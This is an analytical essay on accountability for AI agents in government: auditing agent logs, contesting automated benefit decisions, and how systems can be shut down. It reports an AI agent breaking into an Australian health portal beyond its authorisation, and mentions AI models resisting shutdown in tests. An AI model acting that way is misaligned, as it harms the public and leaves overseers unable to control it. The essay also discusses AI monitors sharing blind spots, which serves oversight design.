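The email arrived 83 days after the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for the delay, but also said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). The failure to detect the breach matters more for the design of oversight than the delay in reporting it, because OpenAI did not record the breach until 54 days after it happened. If OpenAI had reported it then, Services Australia would have known about 29 days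 earlier.

OpenAI held the records of what its agent was trying to do, but the agent's instructions ran on the government's server. A good log on that server could have shown which files the agent opened, and someone watching it could have raised the alarm in June. The agency also needs such a log to check OpenAI's assurance about patient records without relying on the company whose agent broke in. An identifier on the agent's requests might also have helped, if OpenAI had attached one during internal training runs.

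OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that he said this allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another improper access. That is far better than 83 days, but the company still decides what counts as unexpected.

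OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify the government, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so. In November, Albanese promised legislation, planned for 2027, that would create such a duty and a regulator able to impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Infobae notes that the official announcement did not set a deadline for reports or define when a model is out of control.

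No one had given this agent authority over a public decision, so the breach is not a failure of a governing AI collective. But the benefits office could easily end up in the same position. If the company behind its intake model discovered that an update misreads payslips, the office would depend on that company to tell it, unless the office had records good enough for its staff to find the problem themselves.

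### AI auditors

Parliament could work out who knew about the Medicare breach, and when, because people had written to one another about it. If AI agents had handled the notification, there might have been no emails to table. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, sees this as a general problem for accountability in the abstract of his Cooperative AI Foundation talk, *Closing the Democratic Loop* (2026). He argues that employees can object, leak, testify or leave a paper trail, but as agents take over their work, the evidence moves into agent logs. He proposes AI systems that read those logs, test whether an institution has kept specific commitments, issue signed verdicts and report serious violations to people.

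Bakker's main example is AI companies, though he thinks the same design could apply to governments. The design would suit commitments that a machine can check, such as a promise that no hold will last more than five days unless a caseworker reads the file. For a promise to treat claimants fairly, someone would first need to decide what to measure.

AI auditors are attractive because they can check every file. In the benefits office, a random sample of 720 files finds about seven of the day's 400 errors. Suppose an AI auditor reads all the files and catches 270 of the 300 errors that don't involve double payslips. Because it reads payslips with the same model as the intake agent, it catches only 10 of the 100 double-payslip errors. It also wrongly flags 1% of the correct decisions, or 396 files.

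The reviewers would get 676 flagged files a day, few enough to check properly, and 280 of them would contain real errors. At these made-up rates, that is 40 times as many errors as the random sample finds, which is a strong argument for using AI auditors. But if the false-alarm rate were 2%, the reviewers would get 1,072 files a day and could no longer keep up.

Most of the remaining errors would affect people with double payslips, who are involved in 90 of the 120 cases the auditor misses. In each of those cases the auditor's result matches the intake agent's, so managers could easily conclude that the agent was right. Chan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may share weaknesses and fail in the same ways. Buying the auditor from another company should reduce the risk, but models from different companies may also make some of the same mistakes.

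An audit office can test for shared errors by adding payslips that the office has already read correctly and counting how many the AI auditor gets wrong. A simple program that compares the dates on a payslip might catch more of these errors than a second language model. People should also keep checking a random sample of the files the AI auditor approves, since checking only the flagged files can't show what it misses. The audit office should choose the tests, because otherwise the benefits office could decide which of its own mistakes the auditor looks for.

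### The scrutable state

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could make government easier to inspect. His subject is American law, but the problem he describes is more general. Governments need experts to deal with complex technology, and the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to understand its decisions. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during the Supreme Court's deliberations in an air pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

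Administrative law requires agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information. Caputo thinks these requirements have accumulated so much that they make government harder to understand. A recent revision of one air-quality standard changed a single number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble. AI could make such a decision easier to understand by translating technical material, finding the assumptions that matter and letting overseers ask questions about a huge record. Caputo calls a government "scrutable" if outsiders can understand why it made a decision and identify who is responsible.

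He proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system used in an administrative action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An important enough change to a model would count as a change to the rule it applies and require new legal process. Courts would defer more to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. Because one evaluation could cover many decisions, the cost of oversight could grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

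An auditor of the benefits office would find answers to several questions in the dossier, and the rule on model changes would give the office a reason to demand notice from its suppliers. Caputo believes that present technology could support the basic scheme, though it would need legal safeguards and testing in each field. He considers it more speculative that AI could eventually let courts verify the substance of agencies' decisions. He also accepts that scrutability is only a precondition for accountability, as Bovens says of transparency.

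A court that can't read the whole record may not notice what an AI summary leaves out. Agencies can also use AI to write longer justifications, which would offset some of the time that summaries save. A dossier for each system could have the same weakness as the five separate logs unless it also covered how the systems affect one another.

Deference to audits is most doubtful when a court is deciding an individual claim. An audit might correctly find that a benefits office gets 99% of its decisions right, but the claimant could be in the other 1%. An audit can also become outdated without any change to the model. If a large employer switched to payslips that cover two pay periods, the error rate would rise immediately, but the dossier would still describe the same version of the system.

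## How can people contest what the system decides?

An auditor may eventually find that the system misread the warehouse worker's payslip, but the worker's rent is due this month. He needs a procedure that he can start himself and that forces someone with authority to check his income and answer him. Most legal systems offer such a procedure. It can help the person who uses it, but it leaves most of a faulty system's errors in place, because few people appeal and winning an appeal doesn't by itself change the rule or the software. To change those, people need to bring a challenge together or have an institution bring one for them.

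The evidence on contesting decisions includes law already in force and three failures that courts or official inquiries examined in detail. None of these failures involved AI agents.

### What an individual challenge needs

An effective challenge has six parts, and in the invented benefits office the warehouse worker got almost none of them.

| Part | What he needed | What he got |
| --- | --- | --- |
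| Notice | A letter telling him what the office had decided and how to challenge it | A letter saying his claim was awaiting verification |
| Reasons | "We recorded your income as €2,900 a month" | No mention of his income |
| Access to the evidence | The payslip next to the figure taken from it | Neither |
| Independent decision-maker | A person outside the original process who could correct the record | An appeals agent that put him in the slow queue |
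| Suspension of harm | His full €600 while the appeal was open | A hold on the whole payment |
| Remedy | The arrears, any late-rent charges and a corrected file | Nothing before his rent fell due |

Reasons have to be specific enough for the person to disprove them if they are wrong. "Medium risk" accurately described his file but gave him nothing specific to challenge. If he had been told that the system had his income down as €2,900 a month, he could have disproved it with one payslip.

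Suspending a decision during an appeal matters most to people with no savings. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments, since someone who is wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting. The state can try to recover an overpayment later, but a tenant who loses a flat while waiting may not get it back.

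The office also avoided his appeal by never reaching a final decision. A right to appeal against "decisions" does little to protect people if an agent can hold a claim indefinitely, so the law should treat a long hold as a refusal. The remedy must also correct every agent's records. If a court restores his award but the fraud agent keeps the old income figure, his claim could be on hold again next month.

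### What EU law gives a claimant

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on a law instead, and that law must contain suitable safeguards.

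In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a bank then turned down, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

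The fraud agent's rating looks similar, since the payment agent holds every claim rated medium-risk. Review by a caseworker who has 11 seconds per file would probably not change that. However, the ruling concerned a private lender, and courts would have to work out how far it applies to several agents within one agency.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula alone would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

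Article 86 of the AI Act covers more decisions than Article 22, because it also applies when a person decides on the basis of an AI system's output. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. In practice, the right depends on high-risk rules that will not apply to public services until December 2027. Under Article 26(11), an agency has a separate duty to tell people that it is using such a system on them. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, lists it among the rights whose start dates the 2026 amendments were to fix.

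Article 86 gives claimants a right to an explanation but not to a new decision, for which they still need ordinary administrative law. The Act also has a loophole that could matter a lot for collectives. It exempts some systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task", and an example in its preamble, turning unstructured data into structured data, is almost exactly the intake agent's job. If the office classified each agent separately, the agent that made the mistake might fall outside the right to an explanation. A court could avoid this by treating the recorded income as a main element of the decision, whichever agent recorded it.

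### Amendments in 2026, and the British alternative

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Governments seem to have had similar doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the change from a compromise text, and the Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a version that keeps the prohibition. That version would loosen the contract exception by letting a company rely on it even if a person could have made the decision. This would make little difference to a benefits agency, which acts under a statute rather than a contract.

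The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The summaries in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* and the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* don't mention Article 22, so the April wording is only a guide to the member states' position. The Brussels Times reports that talks can start only once the European Parliament has its own position. The original Article 22 applies until the member states and the Parliament agree.

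The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already relaxed its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British claimant has much the same rights after a decision as a claimant in the EU, but the agency does not first have to show that an exception applies.

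### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised welfare debts by "income averaging". It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, correctly declaring no income. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight she was on benefits. People in her position had to prove that they didn't owe the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

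According to the royal commission that reported in 2023, lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the law. The scheme started in 2015 anyway. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and he repeated this in later cases. The department neither appealed his rulings nor stopped averaging. The tribunal did not generally publish decisions at his level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way to learn that someone had won.

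The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017 and criticised how the scheme treated people, but did not find it unlawful. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. A Federal Court case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for Deanna Amato finally got a result in November 2019, when the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. The government had stopped relying on averaging alone about a week earlier, more than four years after the scheme began and 32 months after Carney's first ruling. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully collected about A$750 million from some 381,000 people.

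From 2016, the scheme's software matched the records, averaged the income and generated letters with little human checking. The program used simple arithmetic written by people, not AI in the current sense, and staff had run an early version largely by hand. Automation mattered because it removed the employees who used to contact employers and check the figures, and let the department pursue far more people.

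### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefits in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to them. If a parent could not prove she had paid her share of the costs, however small, the authority often reclaimed the entire year's benefit. It also treated many parents as fraudsters on weak evidence. This affected tens of thousands of families, and some fell into severe debt.

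In 2014 the authority stopped payments to about 300 families who used one childminding agency. The parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed immediately. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct and urged it to compensate the families. That same year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, reached much the same conclusion in a memo, which her superiors disregarded. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found.

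These parents had access to independent judges. But the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019, five years after those payments stopped. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It also criticized parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month.

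The common description of this case as an algorithm falsely accusing families of fraud is only partly right. The authority used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and in 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found that its use of applicants' nationality was discriminatory. But the model selected applications for employees to examine, and the employees decided. The investigation of the 300 families began with human suspicions about the childminding agency. The rule that turned a small missing payment into a ruinous debt came from officials' reading of the law, which judges had approved, so even a perfectly fair model would have left that rule in place.

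### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

In 2016 Arkansas changed how it allocated home care to people with disabilities. Nurses had previously used their judgment to recommend hours of care. Under the new method they filled in a long questionnaire, and software sorted each person into one of about two dozen groups with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32.

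She and others noticed as soon as their hours fell, but the nurses could not explain or change the result. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, took the state to court. In early 2017, a judge temporarily blocked the cuts for the people who had sued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November. In May 2018, about 28 months after the new system started, the trial court barred the state from using the method at all because it had not properly notified the public and invited comments before adopting it. The litigation also exposed coding errors, including one that miscalculated hours for people with cerebral palsy.

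This system left staff the least discretion over the result of the three, although nurses still supplied the answers. The software applied fixed rules and learned nothing from data. The lawyers won by challenging how the state had made the rule, which applied to everyone in the programme, so they did not need to prove that the software was inaccurate. But a procedural victory can be temporary, because a state can adopt the same rule again after proper consultation.

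### Thirty-two errors out of 800

Suppose 2% of the benefits office's 40,000 daily decisions are wrong, twice the rate in the earlier examples. That is 800 errors a day. If 5% of the people affected appeal and 80% of those 40 appeals succeed, the office corrects 32 errors and leaves the other 768 uncorrected.

| Change to the system | Errors corrected or prevented each day |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32 |
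| Every justified appeal succeeds | 40 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 64 |
| Half of the people affected appeal | 320 |
| Everyone affected appeals | 640 |

Better tribunals would help very little here, because even judges who never made a mistake could correct only the 40 cases that reached them. Getting more people to appeal would help more, but that is hard when claimants don't know their awards are wrong. People who were overpaid also have little reason to complain until the agency asks for the money back, as happened to the Dutch parents.

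If the first appeal takes 60 working days, the office makes another 48,000 wrong decisions before anyone rules on it. Managers may not know there is a problem during that time. If only people with wrong decisions appeal, one decision in a thousand leads to an appeal, and a minister could cite that low rate as evidence that claimants are satisfied.

The office's response to losing an appeal matters far more. In the earlier example, misread double payslips caused 100 errors a day. At the same appeal and success rates, five people would appeal and four would win. If the office paid the four and did nothing else, it would make 100 more of these errors the next day. If someone traced one of the four cases to the intake agent and had the agent corrected, that single appeal would prevent about three times as many errors each day as all 32 successful appeals correct. The law could require the agency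 to look for similar cases whenever it loses, reopen them without waiting for appeals, and report the result to the tribunal. Under such a duty, Carney's rulings might have ended Robodebt in 2017.

### Challenging the system together

A group action spreads the cost of lawyers and experts over many people, and can show a court a pattern that no single file reveals. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) sets out its limits. Claimants need a recognised legal ground and proof of who caused the harm. Some courts require concrete injury, which rules out cases about future harm. Others require a separate calculation of each person's loss. Low expected damages also put lawyers off, so someone wrongly denied €40 a month, who would rarely find a lawyer alone, might not find one as part of a group.

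Article 80 of the GDPR helps a little. It lets people ask a qualified non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them. Member states may also let such organisations act without instructions from anyone affected, which is useful when people don't know they have been harmed.

An ombudsman costs claimants nothing and can investigate a whole agency, but usually can only make recommendations. The Dutch tax authority did not properly compensate the 300 families after the Dutch ombudsman's 2017 report, and the Australian ombudsman depended on information from the departments under investigation. An ombudsman would be more effective if it could refer a doubtful rule directly to a court.

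People can also challenge the rule itself. In 2020, Dutch civil-society organisations persuaded a court in The Hague to strike down the legislation behind SyRI, a system that linked government databases to flag people who might commit welfare fraud. The judges found that the law did not fairly balance fraud prevention against the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. The organisations did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly accused. A similar challenge to the benefits office could target the rule that holds every medium-risk claim.

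Cohen and Suzor argue that public contestability requires that people can organise, that power is divided among institutions that check one another, and that the public gets information from independent sources. They write mainly about private AI companies, but they draw on theories of democratic government, and their conditions fit these failures well. They attribute the exposure of Robodebt to complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press coverage prompted by a whistleblower, class actions, the Ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and finally the royal commission. Several of these failed on their own, and it is hard to say which was decisive.

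Benefit claimants find it particularly hard to organise. Students at one school can compare their results, but claimants with double payslips have never met and have no reason to think they have anything in common. Cohen and Suzor suggest public systems for reporting incidents, which would also help people with the same problem find one another. If 50 claimants reported that their recorded income had doubled, a journalist or union could see the pattern without access to the agents' logs.

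They also stress that people who check a company from inside need protection against arbitrary dismissal. People who check a government need the same protection. Carney's term on the tribunal ended in 2017 and the government did not renew it. Whatever the reason, tribunal members who depend on a minister for reappointment are poorly placed to rule against that minister's programme.

### Asking officials to defend the whole system

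A court can decide whether a system is lawful, but a lawful system may still treat people unfairly. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk wants those who run an algorithmic system to justify publicly how it distributes benefits and burdens. This "system-level justification" covers the data, the software, the rule for acting on the software's results, the staff and the outcomes together.

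Pamuk compares it with two more common remedies. One is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the result. The Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that this kind of information might be enough. Pamuk accepts that it helps people get what they want, but argues that it also gives the state more power over them. Her example is a child-protection system that tells parents to move house or give up alcohol to keep their child. They can hardly refuse, they can't check whether the advice makes sense, and they learn nothing about whether the system is fair. The explanation also implies that the problem lies with them.

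This criticism is weaker when the problem is a factual error than when the facts are right but the rule is questionable. On reading "You would have received €600 if your income had been €1,450", the warehouse worker would have seen at once that the office had the wrong figure. But a Dutch parent who learned that she should have kept one more receipt would still not have known why a missing receipt cost her a year's benefit.

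The other common remedy is transparency about the model. Pamuk thinks it mostly empowers experts, who may come from the companies that built the system, because ordinary people and often officials can't interpret the information. Allegheny County has been unusually open about its child-welfare tool, and researchers using what it disclosed have reached conflicting conclusions about whether the tool discriminates. Pamuk thinks the county still has not defended its goals and trade-offs in a forum that reaches the families most affected.

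A system-level justification would require officials to explain what they set the system up to achieve, how well developers trained it to do that, and who gains and loses. Pamuk concedes that nobody may be able to explain why a machine-learning model connects a particular input with a particular result. But officials can still defend their decision to use the model, because they chose its purpose and the errors they would tolerate.

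For the benefits office, the justification might start with numbers like these, which are made up. The office holds 1,000 medium-risk claims a day, 50 of them turn out to involve a real overpayment, and the other 950 claimants wait an average of 12 days. Those 950 claimants therefore wait a total of 228 days for every overpayment the office finds. The minister would have to explain why that is worth it, and why more of the delay falls on people with irregular wages. Engineers can't settle this, and even if a court found the arrangement legal, voters and their representatives could reasonably reject it.

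Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that assigned grades to British school leavers in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled their exams. Almost 40% received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. People could then connect those choices to their effects, and protests followed. The head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior official lost their jobs. Pamuk adds that the algorithm broke no law. No court ruled on this, because the government withdrew the grades within days.

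The case shows that political pressure can act much faster than the courts did in Australia or Arkansas. It is less clear how much the justification contributed. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning, could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and had parents and schools to speak up for them. Benefit claimants have none of these advantages. Pamuk says her approach offers no guarantee, since it also needs an engaged public and an effective way to sanction officials.

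### Delay and the well organised

Handling more appeals takes time and money. If the benefits office had to keep paying everyone who appealed, some people would appeal just to postpone a justified cut. If 60 people a day did this, and each received an extra €350 before losing the case a month later, the office would pay out an extra €21,000 a day. If its 40,000 daily decisions involve an average of €600 each, they cover €24 million a day, so the cost is less than 0.1% of that, even before the office recovers any of the money. Automatic payment would attract more weak appeals, but even ten times as many would cost less than 1%. This seems a reasonable price for keeping people in their homes while someone checks the file.

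A company that loses a public contract can usually survive a few months without the work, and it may gain from holding up a competitor. Albania's procurement law allows AI to freeze a tender automatically after a complaint, which could make it easier to use complaints to delay competitors. A losing bidder should have to persuade a person that the case is serious enough to stop the contract.

Delay within the courts is harder to avoid. Judges can limit it by choosing a few test cases and pausing the rest, and by suspending only the harmful part of a rule. For instance, a court could stop the automatic holds while the office continued to pay claims.

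The worry about well-organised groups is also justified. Cohen and Suzor cite research on online participation schemes in Madrid and Taiwan, where networks of citizens learned to exploit the rules and the same people kept dominating the process. They propose making this influence visible, because groups coordinate whether or not the procedure recognises them. They recommend deciding who may take part by objective criteria instead of by invitation, and offering several routes for a challenge, so that no single group controls access. They also expect that institutions will have to fund people who could not otherwise afford to take part.

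The scope of a remedy matters as much as access to it. When Australia repaid debts it had unlawfully collected, it also paid people who had never complained, and the final order in Arkansas blocked the method for everyone. In cases like these, unorganised claimants benefit from the work of organised ones. A private settlement can instead leave unorganised claimants worse off. If a union persuaded the benefits office to exempt its members from automatic holds, the office might meet its fraud target by holding more claims from casual workers with no union. Regular figures on how long each group waits would show whether this was happening.

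## Who can shut the system down, and what happens when they do?

Several officials and public bodies could lawfully order the invented benefits office to stop using its agents, but few could switch the agents off themselves. A minister could sign the order, for example, but an engineer with the right access would have to carry it out. Someone else would then have to be ready to decide the next day's 40,000 claims, or thousands of claimants would go unpaid. The company that supplies the office's AI model could also stop the system by closing an account, even though it has no public authority.

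The best evidence comes from three cases that involved older technology, not AI agents: a market crash, a fire in a government data centre, and an accounting system that is still in use after the scandal it caused. They show how hard it can be to stop a system that many people rely on.

### From one decision to the whole system

| What stops | Who could act | What it leaves unfinished |
| --- | --- | --- |
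| One decision | A caseworker, an appeal body or a court | Copies of the wrong figure in other records |
| One agent's permissions | The agency's technical staff, or the owner of a database the agent uses | Half-completed payments, and tasks that other agents are waiting for |
| A function, such as automatic holds | The agency's head, the minister, a court or a data-protection regulator | Claims already on hold |
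| A model | The agency, the supplier or a regulator | Other agents that need the model, and copies that other agencies run |
| Everything | The minister, the legislature or a court, and in practice the supplier or whoever runs the servers | Every open claim, and other agencies' work that depends on the office's data |

A caseworker can restore the warehouse worker's €600 while the office keeps running. But if the office has already sent the wrong figure for his income to the tax authority, her correction won't change the tax authority's copy.

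Revoking permissions works because an agent can act only through its access to other systems. Without access to the bank, a payment agent can't pay anyone, even if it is still running. In an opinion piece for the Mail & Guardian, the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky recommends keeping permissions narrow and temporary and enforcing them outside the agent. He also wants officials to demonstrate that they can revoke access immediately without relying on the system to comply. This is a sensible precaution, since some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests.

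Shutting down an agent partway through a task can leave its records wrong. Suppose a payment agent tells the bank to send €600 and then marks the claim as paid. If an engineer revokes all its access between these steps, the money goes out but the file still shows it as due, so the office may pay twice after a restart. If the agent does the steps in the opposite order, the file shows a payment that never happened, and the claimant has to convince someone that nothing arrived. Giving every payment its own number lets the bank reject duplicates. The office should also compare its records with the bank's before it restarts the agent.

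The agency's head could suspend automatic holds while the office went on paying other claims. A minister or a court could order the same suspension, and under the GDPR a data-protection authority can ban a particular use of personal data. But an order to stop making holds doesn't release existing ones. The warehouse worker's money would stay on hold until someone separately ordered the office to pay it.

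Withdrawing a model may stop more than intended, because the intake and appeals agents might both run on it. The benefits minister also can't switch the model off at the tax office if that office rents it under its own contract. Restoring the previous version may be the quickest repair, provided the supplier still has it and that version doesn't have the same fault.

Halting everything is attractive when nobody knows what has gone wrong, because it requires the least diagnosis. It also does the most damage, including to people who have never dealt directly with the benefits office. For example, a city that checks benefit records before granting rent rebates would have to stop granting the rebates too.

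### The five-second pause

A very short stop can be enough when programs are reacting to one another. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. A fund manager was using a program to sell E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

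High-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second, bought for the first nine minutes, then sold heavily for the next three. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For another minute and a half, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves because there were too few other buyers.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the CME paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices stabilised, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Both articles summarise findings that staff of the two US market regulators published that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes those findings among its reports. Slides from the SEC (2010), the stock-market regulator, also place the start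 of the rebound at the pause.

The pause worked by interrupting the cycle in which each program's trades prompted more trades by the others. Nobody had repaired the fund's program, which kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. The exchange had set the trigger for the pause in advance, so nobody had to decide anything in those seconds.

A similar cycle could occur at the benefits office if the fraud agent, which adjusts to caseworkers' decisions, flagged more claims every time they agreed with it. A pause would give someone time to switch off the learning. But it wouldn't fix misread payslips, because the intake agent would misread just as many afterwards. Waiting would also harm claimants more than traders, and finding and correcting a fault may take days.

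Even for the market, the pause was only a partial solution because it covered one contract, and buyers were disappearing from the market for individual shares at about the same time. After trading closed, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at prices far from normal. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June the SEC approved a broader pause: if a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, all US markets would stop trading it for five minutes. A pause for interacting agents would similarly have to cover every agency whose agents were part of the cycle.

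The length of a pause matters too. The regulators' advisory committee thought the CME's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### An unplanned stop in South Korea

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire while workers were moving batteries out of a server room in a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. The fire destroyed one server room. Early the next morning, staff shut down all 709 government systems in the building. Restoring them all took 95 days, according to the National AI Strategy Committee (2026), in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스·혁신 추진방향*.

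Staff could have made a much smaller stop first by cutting the power to the server room. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports from the national audit board's investigation that the centre's manual called for this, but staff had not done it when firefighters arrived. The committee's timeline puts the power cut at 11:02 p.m., nearly three hours after the fire started. An earlier cut might not have saved the other systems, but staff did not turn the power off in time even though they had the authority and a written instruction to do so.

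Recovery was slow partly because nobody had decided which systems to restore first. The manual had no target recovery times, so staff concentrated on the most badly damaged rooms. Five days after the fire, only about 15% of all systems and half of the top-grade systems were working again, according to Bizhankook's *Fire at the National Information Resources Service*. Of the 58 systems with the highest priority, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and 10 of those took more than four.

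Many of the preparations were incomplete. *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* (김, 2026) reports from the audit that 54 of the 709 systems had disaster-recovery arrangements, but staff used only seven of them. Of 690 backups, 237 were in the same room as the original data. The emergency manual was on one official's computer. In March 2024, one agency had asked the centre to set up disaster recovery for a top-grade system. The centre replied a month later that it couldn't until it had settled its policy.

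The centre estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won. The audit board, which included social costs, put it at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). An agency that counts mainly its own losses could badly underestimate what an outage costs everyone else.

A deliberate shutdown should be easier to reverse, because the machines and data would still be intact. But someone would still have to decide which services to restore first and who would do the work in the meantime.

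In October 2026 the South Korean government announced that it would run each of its 76 most important systems at two data centres so that it could restore service within an hour (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*). A second site is good protection against a fire, but it wouldn't help the benefits office with a faulty intake agent, because an identical copy would misread the same payslips. That office needs a fallback that works differently from the system it replaces.

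### Why the Post Office still uses Horizon

Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu has supplied to British post offices since 1999, has stayed in use long after its faults became widely known. Its bugs made money appear to be missing from branch accounts, and courts wrongly convicted nearly 1,000 people who ran those branches, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of the convictions about ten weeks after the government introduced it, but legislation could not replace the software.

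The Post Office tried to build its own replacement for Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued* reports that the budget rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion and that government reviewers rated the project "currently unachievable". The Post Office abandoned that plan in 2025 and turned to outside suppliers. Fujitsu's contract was due to end in March 2026, but the Post Office extended it by a year to keep the service running and said in its official notice that it might need another six to twelve months.

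In May 2026 the Post Office announced that Accenture would take over running Horizon and that OneView Commerce would supply new software for the branches. In *Horizon Replacement Programme*, the Post Office promised that day-to-day operations would stay the same for now, because the priority was to avoid disruption.

The Post Office still has no official date for switching Horizon off. In its latest statement, *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, it says it is working on the timelines and will introduce the new software in phases. Its technology chief, Paul Anastassi, plans to remove every trace of Horizon before 2030, according to Slashdot's *After 16 Years, 'Interim' CTO Finally Eradicating Fujitsu and Horizon*. The contract for running Horizon allows a later shutdown, since it lasts until June 2031 and the Post Office can extend it to 2033, according to TechRadar's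 *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

The decision to keep Horizon running may well be right. Today's versions are not the ones behind the convictions, and an immediate stop would disrupt more than 11,500 branches where people collect parcels, withdraw cash and pay bills. Ending one contract wouldn't remove the system either, because Fujitsu manages only half of Horizon's more than 80 components. The Post Office has the legal authority to stop using Horizon and has said that it wants to do so as soon as possible, but it has nothing to use instead.

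### When the supplier can stop first

A legislature decides what a benefits system may lawfully do, but a supplier may have more power over whether the system runs tomorrow. To stop the system, Parliament would have to pass a law or persuade a minister to act, and staff at the benefits office would then have to carry out the decision. The company that rents out the intake model could revoke the office's access within minutes, for reasons that might have nothing to do with benefits, such as the retirement of an old model or a dispute over an unpaid bill.

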